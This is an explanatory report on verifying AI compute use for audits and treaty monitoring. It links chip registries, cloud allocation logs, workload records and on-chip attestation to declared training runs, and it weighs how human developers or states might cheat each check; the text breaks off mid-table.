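# Tracing AI compute from chips and allocations to declared training runs

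## What the chain would have to connect

Tracing AI compute (computing power) means linking records of computer chips, the people who use them and the AI models that result, so that an outsider can check where a model came from and what else the chips were doing. Proposals for such tracing have different aims. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and outside auditors to check the reports, as a first step towards slowing AI development. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, discusses a possible US–Chinese treaty that would ban any training run above a certain size unless its developer declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. The auditor and the treaty inspector would have much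 the same job, which is to start from a stock of chips and a list of models and establish that the two match.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), sold mostly by Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so engineers mount several in a server, stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together into a cluster, where thousands of chips work on one calculation. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

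A model's developer doesn't have to own any of this. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips by the hour. When a developer rents chips, the holder, who owns or physically controls them, and the user, who computes on them, are different companies and may be in different countries. The holder provides the user with a compute allocation, which is a set number of chips or chip-hours for a stated period. Other developers run their own clusters, so they are both holder and user.

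A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Much of the difficulty in tracing compute arises because the same chips can do both. A cluster can serve customers by day and train a model at night, with no difference visible from outside the building.

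### Why large runs leave a physical trace

Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, but chips cannot. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that support the case for governing compute: training requires physical facilities that use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared compute with other things an inspector might count and found that electricity has too many other uses and stored data takes up too little space.

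Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day by Ansari's account, an average of 150 kW. Runs have grown much larger since. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. But a site's power meter gives only a coarse indication of what is running, since a climate simulation also draws high power for weeks. Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for power-based detection.

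The trace is clearer when measured closer to the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses current from outside the cable. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip in a cluster of 30,000 raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 80,000 a day. Training therefore leaves a detectable mark on a single chip's power supply, but detecting it across a whole data centre is a separate problem.

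This kind of tracing has a minimum scale. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They note that a hundred gaming cards have the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, so a rule that covered tens of AI chips would mean monitoring people who play video games.

### The size of a run, with an example

The size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

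In a hypothetical example, a cluster of 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs for 90 days.

- Speed of the cluster: 30,000 × 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- Running time: 90 × 86,400 = 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds
- Peak capacity: 3 × 10¹⁹ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

No real run gets that much, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 0.4 × 2.33 × 10²⁶, or about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

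A cloud provider would describe the same 90 days as 30,000 × 90 × 24 = 64.8 million chip-hours. Converting chip-hours into the regulator's unit, FLOP, depends on utilisation, which the operator knows better than anyone else. If the operator reports 30% but achieves 40%, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes unreported, more than twice the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Compute accounting tries to expose such gaps by comparing the capacity of known chips with the sum of their declared uses.

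### The four links

A link is one certified connection in the chain, and a false certificate looks different at each.

**Chip to holder.** The certificate is an entry in a chip registry that links a chip's serial number to the company that owns it and the building that houses it. The manufacturer could make the first entry, since it knows what it sold and to whom, and a government agency or an international body could maintain the registry. An early essay in Asterisk pointed out that fewer than two dozen plants in the world can make advanced AI chips, and that the makers already mark each chip with a number that is fairly hard to remove. Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese deal on AI, would require factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling chips, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation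 Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An owner trying to cheat might list a shell company as the holder, or report a chip as scrapped and ship it abroad. Copying a working chip's serial number onto a dead board would be harder to catch, because an inspector would find the right number in the right rack while the working chip ran somewhere else.

**Holder to user.** The cloud provider is the natural certifier for this link. Ansari rates its billing and operating records, which already cover chip type, hours, network layout and power draw, as usable today. The provider can add an identity check like the ones banks make. Under a scheme in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to the chips. For the example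 cluster, the provider would certify that one named developer received 64.8 million chip-hours. The certificate would be false if that developer were a front for someone else. Even an accurate certificate would not reveal the full run if a customer split it among several providers, because each would see an ordinary rental. A developer that owns its cluster has no invoice, so no second party has a commercial reason to get the number right.

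**Chip-hours to workload.** A workload is a program running on a cluster, such as a training run or a service for customers. The simplest certificate is the user's own log, signed by an auditor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to keep a database that records every workload's chip-hours and details such as the user, the model and the data. A company could lie by recording a training run as a service for customers. Less obviously, it could declare a real workload but overstate the hours it needed, which frees the difference for something else. Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but they think further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. The chip could also supply the certificate, or a sensor beside it could check the log.

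**Workload to declared model.** The verifier has to confirm that the workload produced the declared model's weights. The developer would keep a training transcript (the order of the data, the code, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights), and the verifier would rerun randomly chosen stretches to check that the results approximately match it. A false certificate might rest on a transcript for a weaker model than the one the chips trained, or on an accurate transcript that stops before the last round of training. The developer might also forge a transcript that passes the spot checks but reports results it never computed. Baker and colleagues say that catching this kind of forgery would take further tests.

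A checker also has to be able to compare the certificates with one another. If the provider certifies 64.8 million chip-hours and the developer's transcript accounts for 50 million, both documents may be accurate, but 14.8 million chip-hours are not matched to any workload. The checker can detect this gap only if the documents refer to the same chips, dates and model in a form that can be matched.

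### Chips outside the chain

Even if all four links held for the example cluster, its owner could train another model on a second cluster that no registry lists. A chain therefore also requires assurance that no large stock of chips lies outside it.

Baker and colleagues build their framework around this split. They call the party that makes a claim about its compute the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, terms from computer security. The verifier has to check the *declared* uses of compute and, separately, has to rule out *undeclared* ones. The model for this was nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency asks whether a state's declaration is correct and also whether it is complete. Each half then divides in two:

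| | What the verifier must establish | How a prover could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses | The training or inference took place as described | False description |
| Declared uses | The model, data and code obey the rules | Honest description of something forbidden |
| Undeclared uses | Known clusters did nothing large beyond what the prover declared | Secret run on registered chips |
| Undeclared uses | No large clusters exist beyond the known ones | Hidden data centre, or many small sites |

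Tracing compute bears on every row except the one about obeying the rules, because even a perfect record of a model's origin would not show whether it is too dangerous to release. That requires testing the model. For the row on known clusters, the verifier must trace every chip-hour to a workload, including routine ones, as well as trace each declared run back to its chip-hours.

Lifland divides the auditor's task in nearly the same way, into confirming that the compute auditors can see is allocated as claimed and confirming that there are no hidden uses elsewhere. The second part, completeness, is harder to certify because nobody has documents about undeclared chips. The evidence has to be indirect: differences between factory output and the chip registry, inspections of suspect sites, satellite images, and reports from employees. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer may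 also leave the chain without hiding anything, by renting capacity in a country that doesn't participate.

Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to fool. They acknowledge that it can be weaker than this if a prover splits its cheating across checks. For example, a prover could divert some hours from a registered cluster and add a few small hidden sites, staying under the threshold for each check. To prevent this, they propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall one, for instance at half.

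### Fingerprints, commitments, signatures and attestation

Much of the technical work relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

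A developer can therefore hand over a log's fingerprint today, as a commitment to its contents, and keep the log itself private. If an auditor later asks for the log, the fingerprint reveals any alteration. A commitment does not show that the log was true in the first place, but it forces the developer to fix the contents before learning which entries the auditor will pick. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to do this for all of a data centre's traffic. Network taps on every wire to the outside world would fingerprint the data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint for checking in a facility that protects its privacy.

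The same technique works for a model's weights. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, commits to a model's weights once and then proves that a particular reply came from them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the commitment takes about 39 minutes and can be used for about 16 million requests, while producing the proofs takes about 72 times the computing of ordinary inference. Because FlashProve covers only inference, a customer can confirm that the model has not changed but cannot learn which chips trained it.

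A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this text. When a device signs a statement about its own identity, software or activity, the result is an attestation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a working system from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in sealed hardware environments. Before a machine receives the key to a set of encrypted weights, it must return a signed measurement of the software it is running. The measurement must answer a single-use challenge, so the machine's owner can't replay an old answer. The checker then traces the signature through a chain of certificates and looks for revoked keys. These checks depend on the private key staying inside the chip, because an attacker who extracts it can forge signatures that are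 as valid as the real ones.

### Four positions

Some, including Lifland, Dean and Larsen, would build on records. They think company logs and outside auditors can start the work now and better technology can follow. Others would build on the chips, because a processor that signs records of its own work gives a more direct view of the computation than any meter or ledger. A third group, including Kimpson and Cankaya and colleagues, prefers to measure from outside with sensors and taps, so that the verifier need not trust the prover's chips. Skeptics do not expect the chain to be completed between rivals. War on the Rocks argues that any gain in assurance may expose strategic secrets, while limiting exposure leaves uncertainty that domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance.

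## The case for building the chain from records

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge by the hour. Chip sellers and shippers keep invoices and delivery records as part of normal business. Supporters of a records-based chain argue that a government could start collecting and comparing these documents now, without waiting for chipmakers to design new hardware or for data centres to install it. Ansari's readiness ratings support this argument. He classes billing records, cloud access controls and the reporting of large runs as deployable today, and customer identity checks and a chip registry as near-term engineering work.

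Commercial records also have a built-in check, because a provider loses revenue if it understates a customer's hours and gets a complaint if it overstates them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that customers can fake much of the identity data they give a provider but would find billing data very hard or impossible to alter. Providers' records are therefore better evidence of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer was.

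### A registry entry for each chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes starting the records at the factory by requiring manufacturers to register every chip above a set performance level in a central database, recording its owner, location, transfers and declared purpose. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose that producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could check for diversion. They doubt that anyone could secretly build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. To protect privacy, they would consider excluding types or quantities of chips that individuals buy.

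Each later event needs its own report. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Fist and Grunewald propose that owners report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip. The buyer should confirm each resale, since a seller could name a buyer who never received anything. Scrapping is harder to verify because there is no buyer to confirm it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends verified decommissioning, similar to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, to stop supposedly scrapped chips from returning to the market.

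A registry is only useful if someone checks it against real chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors naming a random sample of the serial numbers that a facility reports and asking to see those chips. CNAS worked out how large the sample must be. Suppose the registry lists *S* chips, smugglers have taken *N* of them, and the inspector wants a probability *p* of drawing at least one missing chip. The number of inspections is

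ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

With a million chips in the registry and 10,000 missing, each randomly drawn chip has a 99% chance of being in place. After 229 draws, the chance that every chip drawn was in place falls to about 10%, so the inspector has about a 90% chance of catching the loss. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. As the stock grows, the rule of thumb is to inspect one chip in 2,000 each year.

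By the same formula, it would take about 770 inspections to notice the loss of the 30,000-chip example cluster from a registry of ten million chips. But the formula assumes that the holder of a diverted chip can't produce it when asked. The inspections also can't detect chips that never entered the registry, because inspectors draw their sample from it.

To keep costs down, owners would post the chosen chips to a nearby US trade office at short notice. CNAS estimated that a programme with capacity for 30,000 inspections would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff. It expected routine hardware failures to force 10 to 100 times as many chip swaps as the inspections would. A later measurement narrows that margin. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a US supercomputing centre with 1,056 controlled GPUs replaced about 0.45%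 of them a year, or nine in every 2,000, so one extra removal per 2,000 is still a small burden.

The registry also shows who is responsible for a diverted chip, which is its latest recorded holder under the chain-of-custody rule that Belfield (2025) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each company therefore has a reason to check a buyer before selling and to report the sale promptly. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a cluster able to train a leading model needs so many chips that a random sample should include some of them.

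### Cloud customers and allocation logs

When a cloud company rents out its chips, the registry shows only that company's name, so the company's own records have to supply the next link.

Heim and colleagues sort the provider's data by how close it is to the customer's work. Billing records are furthest away, followed by readings of power use and network traffic across a cluster. Some providers also collect readings from individual machines, such as how busy the chips' cores are. Providers do not normally see the customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues would not require them to.

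A provider can estimate a customer's compute from these records in two ways. It can multiply the peak speed of the assigned chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. This method needs only billing data. It can also use hardware measurements, such as counts of operations performed. Either figure is an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have split the total among several jobs. A customer whose total is below a reporting threshold therefore can't have crossed it with that provider, so nobody needs to inspect its work.

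For the few customers above the threshold, the provider would ask what the cluster is for and compare the answer with the patterns in its machine data. Large training runs tend to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. Using a public dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs, researchers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest following up uncertain cases by hand.

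Providers could also check identities more thoroughly, because so few customers rent clusters of this size. They could adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners.

### Registering a run before it starts

Logs show what a customer used, but a checker also needs a claim to compare them with. Under the Asterisk proposal, anyone with many chips would register a training run in advance, probably with the body that keeps the chip registry. The developer would describe the model, its safety measures, the previous generation's test results and the tests planned for the new one. The data centre could register the run separately, as a check on the developer.

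*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the system automatically flag any chip-hours beyond those the developer registered. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers withhold the chips until the developer has notified the government, as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme. They also suggest that providers monitor large customers who say they are not training anything.

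The United States had a reporting duty of this kind under a 2023 executive order, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer tried to cheat. He also lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to get around a per-run threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring skills from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and shifting computation from training to use. A registry of runs would need to record which earlier model each new one started from, or a developer could build a powerful system from steps that are each too small to register.

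### An audit design for chip exports

Avellar and Grunewald give the most detailed plan for checking these records with existing tools. They wrote it for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, and chose measures it could introduce in about a year. Because BIS has few staff, exporters and accredited private auditors would do much of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

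The first part traces a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the exporter, the recipient and the final facility. An auditor starts with the export licence, purchase order, invoice and the buyer's statement of intended use, and checks that the parties, quantities and destination agree. The auditor then compares these with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's inventory. If the licence and invoice both cover 2,000 chips but the warehouse recorded only 1,500, the auditor knows to look for the other 500 between the invoice and the warehouse. Language models could do much of the reading these checks require.

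Tracing every chip this way would be impractical. Some customers buy from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors that supply a scattered network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit the method to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

The provisioning audit deals with compute that cloud providers rent out. Twice a year, each provider would report the compute it had supplied to each customer above a set size, calculated as

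compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The provider would collect its allocation logs and bills and apply the formula to each job. It would then add up the jobs for each customer and check the total against the chip-hours it billed. For the example cluster, the formula gives 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips were active for all 90 days, or 8.3 × 10²⁵ if the provider reports ten idle days. An auditor can check active time against bills, but the utilisation figure may be a default assumption.

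The audit currently has no law to enforce, because US export rules did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026. Avellar and Grunewald have in mind a future condition on chip sales that would limit how much compute a foreign cloud company could supply to non-US customers.

They also rate how well each measure would detect cheating by state-linked buyers, commercial firms and smuggling brokers. These are their own judgements, which nobody has tested:

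| Measure | What it checks | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Chips went where the seller declared | Low |
| Random return requests | The holder still has the chip nearby | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | The buyer is not a front | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Sellers carried out those checks | Medium |
| Declared use against line of business | The stated purpose is plausible | Low |
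| Provisioning audits | Each customer's total compute | Medium |

Only one measure in the table has a high rating, and it requires the holder to hand over a chip. Under Avellar and Grunewald's definition, a cheat with moderate resources, acting alone, could defeat a measure rated low. These ratings favour using documents to decide which chips and companies to examine, and physically checking a sample.

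### What certified commodities can teach

Avellar and Grunewald compare their document checks to the tracing of sustainable commodities such as palm oil. Certifiers face a similar problem there, since a buyer can't tell certified oil from any other by looking at it. Certifiers use three main custody models.

- **Each item tracked.** A batch keeps its identity from the producer to the final buyer.
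- **Certified stock kept apart.** Certified goods from several producers may mix with one another, but not with uncertified goods.
- **Totals balanced.** Certified and uncertified goods may mix, but a company can sell no more as certified than it bought.

Chips are suited to individual tracking because they carry serial numbers, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and stay intact until someone scraps them. A registry can therefore follow each one for its working life.

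Chip-hours have no serial numbers, and an auditor cannot store them for later inspection. The natural model is to balance totals, as compute accounting does, counting idle time and repairs as well as declared workloads. The rule has to be stricter than it is for palm oil, where a dishonest trader wants to claim too much and the certifier only has to check that certified sales do not exceed certified purchases. A developer hiding a training run wants to declare too little, so a compute auditor has to check for shortfalls as well as excesses.

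Keeping compute separate could work for the largest runs. A provider could reserve a cluster for one registered run and allow no other jobs on it, so an auditor would check one user and one workload instead of thousands. The drawback is that the cluster would sit idle during gaps in the run, because the provider couldn't fill them with other customers' work.

### Tradable allowances

Governments could also allocate permission to compute, and let companies trade it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) adapts the system that many governments use for carbon emissions. A public body would give large AI companies a free annual quota of "AI Allowances", which they could use, sell or save for a later year. Companies that exceeded their allowances would face heavy penalties.

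The quota for each company would be

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computing a company does, measured in FLOP and perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP. Regulators could use the assistance factor to favour clean energy or punish past violations. Suppose two companies each have an output of 100 units, the benchmark is 0.9 and the factor is 1, so each receives 90 allowances. If one needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computing, it uses 80 allowances and can sell ten. If the other needs 1.0, it uses 100 and must buy ten or do less computing.

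Bornstein and Bedi prove, in a simple model, that companies would compute less under this system. A company gains from extra computing at a diminishing rate, set by a constant *k*, and pays a cost *a* for each FLOP. Without trading, it chooses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) FLOP. If each FLOP also uses up an allowance worth *b*, the best choice falls to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). The size of the quota does not appear in the result, so the reduction comes entirely from the price, as it would with a tax. The model takes that price as given instead of deriving it from supply and demand. Since a company's quota depends on its own output, the formula doesn't fix a total for the industry as a cap on emissions would.

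The proposal covers only inference, because Bornstein and Bedi think a limit on all computing would be unrealistic and would damage research. They aim to cut emissions and help smaller companies. Leaving out training is a large gap in a system for tracing declared training runs. The quota would also give companies short of allowances a reason to record inference as training, the opposite of what a company hiding a training run would do. Auditors would need a reliable way to tell inference from training before they could enforce the quota.

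A market in allowances could still produce useful evidence. The buyer and seller must both report a trade for the central account to balance, and both have money at stake. A scheme for training would need its own allowances, which each developer would surrender against a registered run. Saved allowances would complicate the accounts, because a company's use in one year would no longer have to match its quota for that year.

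### Resale, subletting and the honesty of intermediaries

The weakest point in all these designs is that they rely on intermediaries to keep honest records, as resale shows. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know the reseller means to divert them. US law does cover foreign resellers, but investigators may need another government's help to see their books. Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they work with several distributors and use overseas shell companies, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Belfield's rule makes the latest recorded holder responsible, but that does not deter a shell company with no assets and a director who has left the country.

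Subletting makes cloud records unreliable in the same way. If a customer rents 30,000 chips and lets another company use them, the provider's bill records the usage correctly but doesn't name the company using the chips. The provider may notice logins from unexpected places, though customers can disguise these.

Some providers have little reason to scrutinize their customers, because a provider may own a stake in its largest customer or be the same company. Heim and colleagues say that their rules must also cover a developer's internal computing, so that a company can't avoid them by having no outside customers. In that case, an outside auditor would have to supply the check that a paying customer normally provides.

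Supporters of records accept much of this. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their measures depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner, and that companies can forge documents. But they argue that each forgery costs money and adds a chance of error, and that both increase when auditors compare documents from different sources. For example, a seller that fails to report a large customer would still leave traces in its licences and shipping records, and BIS could search these automatically for missing customer checks.

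On resale, CNAS argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would bring indirect sales into the registry, at least on paper. If a buyer failed to notify, the previous owner would remain answerable for the chip, and a random return request could reveal the unreported sale. The argument is convincing for companies that want to keep buying chips or doing business in the United States, but much weaker for a broker who needs only one successful sale.

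Providers can detect split orders by sharing data, as banks do to detect fraud. Suppose a rule limited each customer to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the example developer divided its run equally among three providers. Each provider would report about 3.1 × 10²⁵, well under the limit, and only a combined record would show the breach. Heim and colleagues also suggest measuring the rate of computation as well as the total, to catch developers who use the providers one after another. A provider that hosted all 30,000 chips for 30 days would see only a third of the computation but the full speed of the cluster, which is enough to justify further questions.

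These replies depend on the record keepers being independent. Within one country's market they often are, because sellers, shippers and cloud providers have different owners and competing interests. But a government that wanted to hide a training run could order all of them to keep matching false books, and comparing them would then reveal nothing. A rival state would still have the foreign sellers' records of imported chips, but it would have no outside record of chips made in the country's own factories.

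## The case for making chips certify their own use

A government would gain much less from keeping matching sets of false records if the evidence came from the chips. A cloud provider or auditor sees the hours and the bill, while the chip carries out the computation. Supporters of on-chip certificates want each chip to record what it computed and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner can't read. An inspector would then have to trust the chip's design, but not the sellers, providers and accountants involved afterwards. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because every other method has to infer the computation from outside the chip.

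Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to build much of what is needed. A company that spends billions on a model wants hardware that keeps the weights encrypted, and cloud customers want proof that nobody has read their data or altered their software. Shavit (2023) argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the same features would let governments check large training runs.

### From a chip's memory to a declared run

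Shavit's scheme is for a prover who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. It has six steps.

1. Governments watch the chip factories and keep a chip registry.
2. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the work, copies that piece to the owner's storage and computes its fingerprint.
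3. The firmware stores the fingerprint in memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs it and sends it to a trusted server, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.
4. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run and commits to it by giving the verifier its fingerprint.
5. The verifier picks chips at random from the registry. An inspector checks each one's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering, either on site or at a neutral location.
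6. For each logged fingerprint, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript of the run that led to them. The verifier checks the transcript and then checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

The random timing matters because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot. Chips would also have to refuse any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that keep logs. Nvidia once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

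A piece of the weights contains millions or billions of values, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same piece by chance. Shavit leaves open the research problem of how to prevent deliberately forged transcripts. The developer needs transcripts for small runs too, because the logged piece doesn't show how large the run was. If the developer refuses to supply one, the verifier treats the refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

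### How many chips to inspect

The sampling works as in the CNAS plan for smuggled chips, except that Shavit's inspector looks for evidence on chips that are still in their racks. If a share *f* of the registered chips took part in a run, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips took part, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

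The formula assumes that the registry is complete and that the owner cannot influence the draw or alter a chip after learning the inspector has picked it. It also assumes that every chip in the run carries evidence the inspector will recognise. Treating the checks as independent is a good approximation as long as the sample is a small part of the stock. The completeness of the registry matters most. If half the chips in the run were missing from it, *f* would fall to about 0.5% and the chance of detection to 78%.

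Shavit's formula accounts for chips that took part but did not log a snapshot. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the probability that it takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − *e*⁻³, or about 95%. This reduces the useful share from 1% to 0.95%, and the 300 checks then succeed 94% of the time. With an average of one snapshot every 30 days, the checks would succeed only 85% of the time. More frequent snapshots improve the odds but slow the training, because thousands of synchronised chips may have to wait while one of them pauses.

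Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor chips worldwide. He assumed that the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, and that inspectors should have a 90% chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP training run within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this requires 232 inspectors, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips. With ten million chips of H100 speed, about 6,000 checks a year would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

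A developer trying to hide a training run would gain little by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors would have more chances to sample those chips, and Shavit calculates that the chance of escaping detection would rise by less than five percentage points. Splitting the run among several companies would work better if inspectors audited only one of them. An international verifier would therefore need to sample chips from all the companies as if they had a single owner.

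The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The run must continue far enough past the limit to make later snapshots likely. Verifiers can compensate by searching for runs half as large as those they want to catch.

A more serious gap in Shavit's scheme is that it can't cover every chip. Older chips may lack the security features. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to tell this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and anyone hiding a training run would choose those. He suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they can't train a large model together, but leaves open how an inspector would check afterwards that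 the owner had kept to those limits.

### Workload certificates

A snapshot shows what was in one chip's memory at one moment. Baker and colleagues propose a fuller record, a workload certificate, in which trusted system software describes a whole job and signs the description.

A developer who loads a program onto the cluster declares whether it is for training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the program's code and behaviour. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the finished weights are the cluster's main output. The software can make these checks itself or sign a log for the verifier to test later in a secure facility. The certificate states that particular code and data produced a particular model, so it covers the links from chip-hours to workload and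 from workload to model.

A developer might withhold an unfavorable certificate. To prevent this, each chip could count the certificates it has issued, in storage that only the trusted software can change. When the verifier sent a fresh challenge, the chip would return a signed count. Each certificate could also state the job's chip-hours, so compute accounting would expose a missing certificate even without the count.

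Another way to evade monitoring would be to connect unmonitored chips to a monitored cluster and run the forbidden part of the work on them. Baker and colleagues propose that each monitored chip require proof from the others that they run the same software.

Checking the declaration is harder than signing it, because a developer can disguise weights as another kind of output or write code that does something different from what it appears to do. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved research problem. They cite a limited open-source version of workload certificates from 2023, but a certificate that holds up against a determined state would need much more work.

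### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

AI chips are fast and complicated, which makes their security hard to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the checks on how a chip is used to a simpler "guarantee processor" beside it. The design, called flexHEG, would be fully open source so that rival governments could examine it. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

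A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt and sign them. Guarantee processors on different chips could also exchange signed messages and combine their records into one statement about the whole cluster. The statement might give an upper limit on the FLOP a developer used to train a model, without revealing the exact figure or any technical details.

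If someone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system would erase the chip's secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign anything. Owners or governments could also choose a version that permanently disables the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper-detection system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Tracing compute requires less tamper protection than enforcing a promise about future use. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that an enclosure used for verification only has to show signs of tampering, because a prover who opened many enclosures couldn't hide it from inspectors. A state that has openly abandoned a treaty doesn't mind if inspectors find broken seals, so enforcing a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip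 before the state can get round the rules.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Version | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and can't be added to existing chips |
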